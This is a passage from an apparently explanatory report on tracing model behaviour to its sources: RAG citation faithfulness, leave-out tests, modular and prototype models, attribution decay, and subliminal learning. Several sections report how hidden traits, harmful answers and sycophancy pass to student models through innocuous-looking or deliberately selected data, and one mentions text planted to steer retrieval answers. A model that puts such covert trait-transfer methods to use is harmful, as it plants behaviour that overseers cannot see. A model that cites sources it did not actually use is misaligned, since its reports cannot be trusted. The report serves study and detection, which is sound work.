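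A good log of such a run includes the query, the identity and version of each passage, its rank, the exact text that went into the model's input, the version of the model, and the answer with its citations. This lets an engineer locate many errors. The right leaflet may have been missing from the corpus, or it may have ranked sixth when only the top five went into the input. If it was among the five, the model used it incorrectly or not at all. The log needs the text of the passages as well as their addresses because a web page can change after the system retrieves it.

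The log shows which passages the model had available, but not which ones affected the answer. Citations are supposed to show this, and how well they can depends partly on how the system makes them. Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that support it. They fetch those pages too late to influence the answer, so the citations never show where the answer came from. Other systems cite as they write. According to Hardinges and Bejan, Anthropic's Claude gives each retrieved chunk an identifier and cites the identifiers, and an optional feature copies quotations word for word from the stored chunks. The Pleias-RAG models generate the quotations themselves, which is more flexible but can't guarantee that a quotation matches its source.

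### Leaving passages out

An auditor can test whether a passage affected an answer by leaving it out and measuring how much the probability of that answer changes. Here are made-up figures for two models that read the same five passages, answer that the age limit is eight, and cite the hospital's leaflet:

| Passages in the model's input | Probability of "eight", model A | Probability of "eight", model B |
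|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All except the cited leaflet | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The leaflet states the age limit, so in both cases the citation supports the answer. But the leaflet did little to cause model A's answer. It raised the probability by two percentage points, and all five passages together raised it by five, so model A would almost certainly have answered "eight" without reading anything. To explain the 0.90, an auditor would have to go back to the training data.

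Model B did depend on the passages. Removing the leaflet made little difference only because another passage also gave the age. An auditor who removed only the cited page could not tell the two models apart.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, deal with this by removing many random combinations of passages. Their program usually works with single sentences. It deletes a random subset of them, recalculates the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other subsets. Then it fits the formula

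logit(*p*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

where *p* is the probability of the answer, *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight *w*ᵢ becomes the sentence's score. Since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting method pushes most of the scores to zero. This also reduces the number of runs it needs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98.

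Suppose that only the two passages giving the age affect model B's answer, and that either one alone gives the answer a probability of 0.93. Removing just the leaflet lowers the log-odds of the answer by 0.36. Fitted to all four combinations of the two passages, the formula gives each a score of about 2.6, which reflects their importance much better. It is still only an approximation. With neither passage, it predicts a probability of 0.25 instead of the true 0.10, because adding up scores can't represent that either passage is enough.

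ContextCite can also calculate scores for a single phrase of the answer, such as the age. Deleting a sentence can complicate the scoring because it may change the meaning of the next one. If a leaflet reads "Doxycycline is an exception. It can be given at any age", removing the first sentence could make the second seem to be about tetracycline.

### Planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested citations in another way. They took a few words from a statement that Command R+ had cited, pasted them onto the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The words were usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", which is not evidence by itself. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words instead of citing what it had used.

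When the original statement reappeared, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if that passage was chosen at random, 57 percent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else. According to the paper's abstract, up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, but this is the rate after someone has planted words to attract a citation, not the share of a hospital assistant's ordinary citations that are misleading.

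Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a model with 7 billion weights and four sets of about 500 questions. They compared each result with what the model cited when nothing was planted. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, planting four words moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on the three sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on the set based on other web pages.

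The comparison mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another statement. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 100 percent of the time without planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them for being cited, and 79 to 90 percent of the time after planting. When they counted only citations attached to the right statement, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations of the planted statement, which avoids the worst of the problem with counting citations anywhere in the answer, but they report no run without the planted words.

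In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead. They acknowledge another interpretation: a model that has to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the altered one, because it now contains the words of the claim. That seems plausible here, since the summary already mentioned the Joker. They have not checked by hand how many cases are like this.

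They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. This training did not make the citations more faithful. Two agents moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The rewards did not depend on which passage a statement cited, so there was little reason to expect improvement. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

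### When the page and the weights disagree

If a page contradicts what a model learned in training, the answer shows which one the model used. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments whose results seem to conflict. In a 2021 study, researchers replaced a name in a passage with another, and models still gave their memorised answer 47 percent of the time. In a 2024 study, the false passages were fluent and coherent, and models followed them 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The amount of evidence also matters. In a third study, which supplied 50 to 100 passages, models relied on memory less than 3.6 percent of the time.

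A hospital whose leaflet is newer than the model wants the model to follow the leaflet. But following the supplied text is dangerous when that text is wrong. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 percent to 33.7 percent when the text it received contained plausible contradictions.

Engineers have looked for a component that makes a model rely on its input rather than its memory, or the reverse. Attention heads carry information between positions in a text, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work that identified heads that seemed to promote the use of one source or the other. Later work found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between input and memory changes slightly, so adjusting a single head is not a reliable way to make a model follow its documents.

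The documents can also contradict one another, as the hospital leaflet and the CDC's advice on doxycycline appear to. A model's own knowledge can be inconsistent too, so that it gives the age limit as seven or eight depending on how the question is worded. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures this inconsistency by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Its hypothesis is that answers vary more for facts that change or that people dispute. A hospital could use such a measure to find the subjects on which its assistant most needs a document.

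This weakens the claim that a hospital can delete knowledge by deleting a document. If a leaflet gave the wrong age and the model had also learned that age in training, the error could survive the leaflet's removal. After deleting a document, an engineer should ask the question again without supplying any passages, to check whether the model still gives the wrong answer.

### How often sources support the claims

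A reader can check whether a cited page supports an answer, even without knowing what caused the answer. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model.

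Support fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79 percent to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 percent to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts from different pages when they had too many to combine.

The scoring was strict. Another language model judged whether each page supported the claim and counted uncertain cases as failures. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the earlier sentences that had no link. Some of those sentences may have been the tested model's own conclusions, which no page would support. People checked between 50 and 100 of the judgments to calibrate the judge.

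Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one set of research tasks ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another set, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. These percentages are hard to interpret without the questions and scoring rules used.

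The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a much larger audit, reported in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45 percent of the responses had significant issues and 31 percent had sourcing problems.

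beSpacific's summary of the findings, *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, also reports that 20 percent of responses had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its responses, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier that year. The models behind all four assistants have changed since, so the figures are a poor guide to the assistants' current performance. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

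### The origin of the page itself

An answer can accurately cite the page that caused it even when the page is false. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported one such problem. Its *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (September 2026) reported a similar finding by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group.

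Chatbots can also be good at rejecting propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots challenged the false claims more often. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had in fact shelled it. These findings are compatible because a chatbot may reject a famous falsehood in a question and still rely on an unreliable outlet for a less familiar story.

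The origin of a web page is often unknown. A clinic's website may give an age limit for tetracycline without an author or a date, and the clinic may have copied the limit from another site or asked a language model to write the page. The sourcing could even be circular if a chatbot gives a wrong age, someone publishes the answer, and the chatbot later finds that page and cites it as confirmation.

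A hospital can avoid much of this by restricting its assistant to documents it has approved, each with a record of its author, reviewer and version. The assistant will then know less. For example, if nobody adds the CDC's guidance on Rocky Mountain spotted fever, it won't find the exception for doxycycline. A system that searches the open web needs other protection, for example against people who plant text to control its answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite consistently identified the planted text in such attacks, because removing it changed the answer.

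### Looking up the next token

A nearest-neighbour language model builds retrieval into the prediction of each token. It keeps a large table with an entry for every token in a collection of documents. The entry stores the network's internal representation of the preceding text and the token that came next. To continue a sentence, the program finds the entries whose preceding text is most similar and lets them vote, with closer entries counting more. It then mixes the vote with the network's own prediction:

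*p* = λ *p*(lookup) + (1 − λ) *p*(network)

For the words "do not give tetracycline to children under", if the entries give "eight" a probability of 0.9, the network gives it 0.6, and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.225 + 0.45 = 0.675. Each entry comes from an identifiable place in a document, so an auditor can see which sentences contributed to the 0.225. Deleting a document's entries immediately removes their contribution. The network's 0.45 remains, and if the network also trained on that document, some of the document's influence remains too.

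If each representation has 4,096 two-byte numbers, the table for a billion tokens takes up about 8 terabytes before compression, and the program has to search it for every token it writes. The lookup improves the quality of the text when similar openings lead to the same continuation, and harms it when they don't. For example, a sentence about doxycycline may look very much like one about tetracycline but end with different advice.

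### Removing a whole dataset

*FlexOlmo*, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, trains a separate part of the network on each owner's data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with a model of 7 billion weights trained on public text. Each data owner gets a copy of this model and trains a new module, called an expert, on its own documents without changing the public model's weights. An engineer then combines the experts into one network. At every layer, a component called a router selects which experts process each token. To withdraw an owner's data, the engineer removes that owner's expert.

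Because the owners train their experts separately, removing an expert leaves the system that would have existed if its owner had never joined. This is an exact removal test that takes almost no computation, which no method in the previous section could provide. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the system got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

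The test is no longer exact if the engineer uses an optional step that adjusts the router after the experts are combined. This step trains on public documents chosen because they resemble the private ones, so a trace of each private dataset can affect how the router handles the others. Skipping the step lowers the average score by about one point.

A version of FlexOlmo trained on public text and three other datasets averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A conventional network with experts, trained on all the data together, scored 51.5 but took twice as much computation to train. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the datasets separate therefore lowered the score by nearly four points when both systems were trained on the same data, but did not lower it when they used the same amount of training computation.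 Running FlexOlmo with three active experts took 2.5 times as much computation per answer as running an ordinary model of the original size.

Data can only be removed one whole dataset at a time. If a hospital contributes 10,000 leaflets and one gives the wrong age, the hospital has to withdraw the expert trained on them or retrain it without that leaflet. In the experiments, training an expert took 50 billion tokens. If the public text contains the same mistake, removing the hospital's expert won't correct it.

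### Labelling the parts of a prediction

PRISM doesn't separate documents at all. It makes each prediction out of parts that an auditor can inspect. Just before an ordinary language model chooses a token, it has a list of numbers, *z*, that represents the text so far. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, compare this list with a bank of learned patterns called prototypes and keep only the most similar ones. Their largest models have up to 16,384 prototypes and use at most 32 for each token. The program writes *z* as

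*z* = *a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + … + *a*_k*p*_k + *r*

where the *p*'s are the chosen prototypes, the *a*'s measure how strongly each one applies, and *r* is whatever they leave unexplained. The last step from *z* to the scores of the possible tokens only multiplies and adds, so the program can calculate separately how much each prototype raised or lowered the score of every token.

Training also pulls each prototype towards the representations of real passages, so each prototype has neighbours in the training data. In one example, a small PRISM model continues a children's story in which something broken "can be fixed with a little". One prototype favours "bit", which completes the stock phrase "a little bit". Another favours practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third favours "love" and "care". An auditor can look up training passages near each prototype.

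The loss in quality varied with the training data. Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models with 1.6 billion weights on 10 billion tokens each. On one corpus, their average scores on seven tests were almost identical, at 48.95 and 48.89. On another, PRISM scored 47.3 and the ordinary model 49.7, and PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to catch up. PRISM predicted text less accurately in every matched comparison. PRISM's extra parts slowed training by less than 3 percent.

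In return, tracing becomes much faster, because PRISM can store a short record of which prototypes each training token used. On a model with 124 million weights, searching these records was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, the influence method that Grosse and colleagues used. The two methods picked out many of the same passages, but that doesn't show that either was right.

An engineer can also reduce the influence of prototypes while the model is running. Ley and colleagues found 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and suppressed them in 50,000 generated texts. Another language model rated the sexual content of the texts from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 0.67 to 0.15 with almost no change in the rating for quality. The earlier layers still contain whatever they learned from the training data, and suppression changes only how that learning reaches the output, so Ley and colleagues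 go too far when they describe this as effectively removing the impact of some of the data.

The prototypes cover only the last step of the calculation, so they can't explain why the earlier layers produced a particular *z*. The passages near a prototype are just the ones that resemble it most. Ley and colleagues have not retrained a model without those passages, so it is unknown whether the prototype would have formed anyway.

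## The case that many learned behaviours have no traceable origin

Chen, Luo and Pan's models learned to copy even without the text that had helped most. A PRISM prototype might likewise have formed without the training passages nearest to it. Sceptics about tracing expect this to be normal in large models. They think better influence scores and more complete search indexes won't solve the problem, because many behaviours have no particular source to find.

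### A hundred copies of four numbers

The model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shifts from 4 to 2 when the 10 is removed. If it is trained on a hundred copies of each number instead, the mean is still 4. Removing one of the 10s leaves 399 numbers that add up to 1,590, so the prediction falls by about 0.015. Removing all hundred lowers it to 2.

Someone who tested the 10s by removing them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. If the model rounds its prediction to a whole number, much as a language model has to name a single age limit, these tests show no effect at all, because the answer stays at 4 until 31 of the 10s have been removed.

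A pretraining corpus is full of redundancy, such as the ten thousand pages that warn against tetracycline. De Kleer's truth maintenance system would have listed each page as a separate support for the warning, but a neural network keeps no such list.

The 10s as a group are responsible for half of the prediction, so the arithmetic doesn't show that it has no origin. But an auditor has to know which examples belong together before testing them as a group, which is easy when they are identical numbers. A model might have learned to be cautious with children's medicines from a mix of leaflets, lawsuits and novels. Nobody can find the right group by testing every possible one, since even 400 examples form about 10¹²⁰ groups.

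### Switching off parts of an image generator

Zheng Dai and David Gifford, computer scientists at MIT, looked for the same effect in diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how they avoided retraining a model for every image they wanted to remove. They built each generator as an ensemble of many small networks, each trained on a different subset of the images. To see what the generator would have produced without a certain photograph, they switched off the networks trained on it. FlexOlmo works on the same principle but removes a whole dataset at a time.

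Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. They also trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data, and the two kinds produced images of about the same quality by standard measures. They then worked out how generated images would have looked without each piece of training data in turn. An image's counterfactual radius is the distance between it and the most different of these alternatives. If the radius is small, no single piece of training data made much difference to the image.

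The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law:

*r* ≈ *C* / *n*^α

where *n* is the number of training images and *C* and α are constants. The four-number model behaves almost like this with α = 1, since removing one 10 moves its prediction by 6/(*n* − 1). With α = ½, going from 256 images to 160,000 would cut the radius to a twenty-fifth. Dai and Gifford call the pattern "attribution decay". It appeared whether they compared images pixel by pixel or by meaning.

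They also tested whether switching off networks had caused the pattern. At small scale, they trained 1,282 separate models, and the radius still shrank. It also shrank when they used text prompts and when they removed the same fraction of the data at every size. The retraining check is the most important because an ensemble spreads its training data over many networks by design, which could make each image matter less than it would in a single large network. For the largest training sets, however, the evidence comes only from ensembles.

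The check with a fixed fraction is harder to interpret, because the effect of removing a group depends on what is in it. A random quarter of the 400 numbers contains about 25 of each value, and removing it typically moves the mean by roughly 0.1, whereas removing the quarter that consists of 10s moves it by 2.

### One artist out of 744

Removing everything by one artist is a better test of what people mean by a source. Dai and Gifford trained a generator on public-domain works by 744 artists and regenerated an image with each artist left out in turn. The resulting pictures, shown in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), look very much alike. Dai and Gifford found the same pattern with photographs of people, where removing every picture of any one person made less difference as the collection grew.

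Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece did not affect it, and that if this holds for every piece, it makes little sense to credit any of them. The second step is correct, but readers can easily infer too much from it. A power law never reaches zero, so each artist's effect became small without disappearing. Artists also resemble one another, so if someone removes one Impressionist, the generator can still learn the style from the others. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of removing all of Picasso's work and still getting an image that resembles a Picasso.

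Dai accepts that the group matters. Yavuz asked whether a generator trained without any David Hockney could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash*, and Dai thought it might if the data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. But Dai also said that without any artworks the model would not exist. An auditor can therefore establish that the images come from art, but can't divide the responsibility among 744 people in a way that a removal test would confirm.

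That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pay artists according to their influence or sue over a particular image. Dai called it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts will need other ways of deciding whether a model copied something. Yavuz notes that a company might still be liable for how it trained the model, because that question doesn't depend on any one output.

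Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) presented such proof as impossible. MIT's account is more careful, using the word "often". Extrapolating to commercial generators is still reasonable, since companies train them on far more images than Dai and Gifford used.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In attribution decay, the relevant data are easy to recognise but no single item matters. Researchers have also found datasets that clearly change a model, though nobody reading them could tell why.

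Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a student on the numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. When the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers, its students gave harmful answers too. Cloud's team called this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

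Cloud's team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy doubted the filtering was good enough to remove every trace of the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

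Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, ran a stricter test by fixing the text's meaning. They gave a teacher model that favoured one animal 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes, and told it to paraphrase them faithfully. Another model scored each paraphrase and threw out any that changed the meaning. When the teacher favoured dolphins, students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. For eagles, the difference was 11 points. For three other animals it was between two and four points, and one of those differences could have been due to chance.

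The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

A hospital could therefore have a language model reword its leaflets to train another model, check every sentence against the original, and still pass on a trait of the first model. Nobody knows whether a medical attitude, such as reluctance to recommend antibiotics, would pass in this way. Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, in one small model.

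### Why it works best between copies of one model

A made-up network with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how training on a number can pass on a preference. Suppose the network outputs *u* + *v*, its preference for owls is *v*, and both weights start at zero. Raising *v* to 1 creates a teacher that outputs 1. A student that also starts from zero is then trained to output 1. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student now outputs the same number as the teacher and has half the teacher's preference for owls.

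Now suppose a different network outputs *u* − *v*. Training it on the same number gives *u* = 0.5 and *v* = −0.5, which is a dislike of owls. Training on the number passes on the preference only if the student's weights are connected in the same way as the teacher's.

Cloud's team proved a general result of this kind, which *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, training the student for one small enough step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

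In real models the connections between owls and numbers seem accidental. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of a model before using it as both teacher and student. If the preference passed from teacher to student through meaningful associations, such as cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Hadley and Gultepe point out that someone could trace a behaviour to the right data and still not see how the two were related.

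In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the student has to share with the teacher. They used small Pythia models whose makers had separately varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. For each pairing, they measured how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much.

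| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared origin isn't necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also found that some of the signal lay in how often each number occurred. When they kept those frequencies and shuffled everything else, students of the Pythia models still acquired between 40 and 92 percent of the preference, while students in another model family acquired only 5 to 36 percent. Anyone who counted the numbers could therefore have seen some of the signal, but the counts would not have shown that the preference was for elephants.

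The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights and appeared only when they used LoRA, a common method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small addition to the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that every model trained on another's output has inherited its quirks.

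### What a record of the teacher can tell

The effect depends so much on which model wrote the data that an auditor who can't learn anything from the text may learn a lot from its provenance record. If the record shows which model was the teacher, the auditor can ask that model about its favourite animal, which is much easier than searching ten thousand lists of numbers for signs of a preference for owls. The auditor can also check whether the teacher and student share a base model. Gisler and colleagues suggest both tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data.

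A record of the teacher model needs to include its instructions as well as its name. In the owl experiment, the teacher was an ordinary GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls. An auditor whose record listed only "GPT-4.1" would examine a model with no special preference for owls.

A model can sometimes learn a preference from data that no teacher model produced. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with lists of numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They used influence scores to estimate how far each number would push a small Llama model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. Then they trained new copies of the model on the same lists, but had the training ignore 27 percent of the numbers. When training ignored the numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, the model chose elephants 80 percent of the time,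 up from 17 percent before training. When it ignored those that pushed hardest towards elephants, the model almost never chose them. Ignoring a random 27 percent changed very little.

The relevant record is the list of ignored numbers and the reason for choosing them. Reading the lists would not reveal the behaviour's origin, and the numbers that work for one model don't work for another. But influence scores identified the right numbers, and retraining confirmed the result, so the origin was still traceable.

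The same can happen with text that people might use in practice. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, took a public collection of 740,000 preference pairs and had a model select the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to be sycophantic. The selected pairs look unrelated to flattery, yet training on them made models more sycophantic, including models from other families. An auditor who knew exactly who wrote each pair would find nothing wrong with any of them.

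Hu and colleagues also developed a program, SALVE, to detect such effects. It searches for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce the suspicious data. It first adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for the prompt, then uses the same model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number lists from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, SALVE's prompt named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that did not use the model to put anything into words never named it. SALVE even identified the animal from lists that had hardly changed the student model.

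That weakens the sceptics' case, because a program can sometimes recover what a reader can't. But Hu and colleagues built all their test data to carry a hidden trait, and the recovered prompts contain invented details. One of the sycophantic prompts, for example, also mentions being judgmental about carbs. A developer who ran SALVE on ordinary data would have to decide which parts of the recovered prompt to believe.

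### Behaviours that do have a source

Memorised text is the clearest exception to the sceptics' argument. If a model writes out a random 20-digit serial number that appears on only one page of its training data, that page is almost certainly the source, because the chance of the model producing the number without it is about 1 in 10²⁰. When many pages contain the same passage, the model may not have needed any particular copy to learn it, but the passage is still the source.

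How often this happens depends on the system and on what people ask for. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows users of a music generator which training songs are most similar to its output. They treated memorised songs separately from merely similar ones. Music generators produce near-copies so rarely that the researchers couldn't count on the 26 people in their study encountering one. Yavuz notes that image generators can reproduce specific works when users ask for them, so the average over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what happens when a user is trying to get a copy.

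A few documents can also give a large model a specific behaviour, even if the model never repeats their text. Hadley and Gultepe mention that even a small number of examples in a large dataset can distort what a model learns. This is compatible with redundancy, because a language model can learn different things from different pages, whereas every example affects the four-number model's single prediction. If only three pages in a corpus discuss a rare drug, removing them may remove nearly everything the model knows about it, even if billions of other pages remain.

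This gives an auditor a rough idea of where tracing is worth trying. An odd claim about a rare drug probably has a source that someone can find, while the general advice to keep tetracycline from young children probably has thousands. A behaviour's importance doesn't indicate whether it can be traced, because a dangerous error might come from one page or from a mistake that many websites repeat.

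It is also an open question, according to MIT's account, whether attribution decay carries over from images to large language models. Text corpora are enormous, which should make redundancy worse. But the counterfactual radius measures how much an image changes, and a small change in a sentence can matter a great deal. For example, changing the age limit from eight to seven barely alters the text of an answer but makes it wrong for some of the children it applies to.

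### Auditing the model instead

An auditor who can't find the origin of a behaviour can still test the finished model. A hospital can ask its assistant about tetracycline for children of every age, in hundreds of different wordings, and correct any errors it finds without knowing the training data. The test has to match the way people will use the system. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt.

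Behavioural tests can only find what somebody thinks to test for, so Cloud's team recommends monitoring what happens inside models as well. This may work for hidden traits, because *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the training data left the students with almost none of the trait.

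Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found the traits in the weights. They trained student models on number lists from teacher models with 35 different interests, from cats to refrigerators. They then compared each student's weights with the original model's and translated the difference into the words it made more likely. This identified nearly every student's trait without using the training data or prompting the student.

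But the inspection identified only the subject, not the attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues had also told some teachers to hate cats. Students of those teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of their answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. If a similar inspection of a hospital's assistant turned up "tetracycline", the hospital would still have to test whether the assistant had become too willing or too reluctant to recommend the drug.

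Egan and colleagues look for traits that nobody has named in advance. They have one teacher model write several datasets on different tasks, then train a fresh copy of the same model on each. Each task requires different changes to the weights, but the teacher's trait should push every copy the same way, so their program searches for the direction in which the weights moved most consistently. An engineer can then push the weights further in that direction and see what the model talks about. In the experiments, it brought up the teacher's favourite animal in answers on unrelated subjects. The program always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a way of screening for traits and leave people to judge whether the direction reflects one. The method also needs several datasets known to come from the same teacher, so an auditor must already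 know something about where the data came from.

A hospital can use any of these methods to find that its assistant is too reluctant to recommend antibiotics, but none of them can show whether a labelling guideline called for the reluctance, someone planted it, or the assistant picked it up by accident from another model. The hospital may be able to train the reluctance away without knowing its origin. But the data that caused it will still be there when the developer trains the next version, and other assistants trained on the same data may have the same fault.

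## Do influence scores predict what happens when data are removed?

Suppose a developer wants to make a hospital's assistant less reluctant to recommend antibiotics. The developer could score the training data for influence on that reluctance, delete the highest-scoring pages and retrain. This will work only if the high-scoring pages cause the reluctance. Retraining without them tests this directly, so researchers treat it as the standard of proof. Researchers often check only whether the high-scoring pages are on the right subject, but a method that only measures resemblance would pass that test too.

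### Why retraining checks are rare

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even the linear datamodelling score, which tests groups of examples instead of single ones, takes hundreds of retrainings. Most checks are therefore small. When Berdoz and colleagues retrained models from scratch to validate their evaluation, they used four test samples and removed at most 0.6 percent of a small training set.

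Small effects are hard to measure because identical training runs produce slightly different models. Suppose the rate at which a model warns about tetracycline varies between such runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and removing one page lowers the rate by 0.1 points. If the developer trains *n* models with the page and *n* without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/*n*) points. To make the effect twice as large as the standard error, *n* has to be 3,200. If removing a large group of pages lowers the rate by ten points, a single run of each kind would usually reveal it. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) removed single photographs from an image classifier's training data and retrained it. Even the effects measured this way, which are supposed to be the true ones, were noisy.

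### Removing, reweighting and replacing

The influence function estimates the effect of reweighting a page rather than removing it, and early comparisons with retraining gave mixed results. In a tiny network that Basu and colleagues trained to classify irises, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

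To measure the actual effects, they had removed an example and continued training the finished network. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that this procedure is not valid for most applications of deep learning. The starting point can completely change the measured effect, as a made-up model with two weights shows. Let *v* be the model's tendency to warn about tetracycline and *u* some other weight. The model fits page A perfectly when *u* + *v* = 1 and page B perfectly when *v* = 1. Training on both pages ends at *u* = 0 and *v* = 1. The measured contribution of page B then depends on where training starts after the page is removed.

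- If the developer starts again from zero with page A alone, both weights rise equally and training stops at *v* = 0.5. Page B had doubled the tendency to warn.
- If the developer continues training the finished model on page A alone, nothing moves, because *u* + *v* is already 1. Page B appears to have had no effect.
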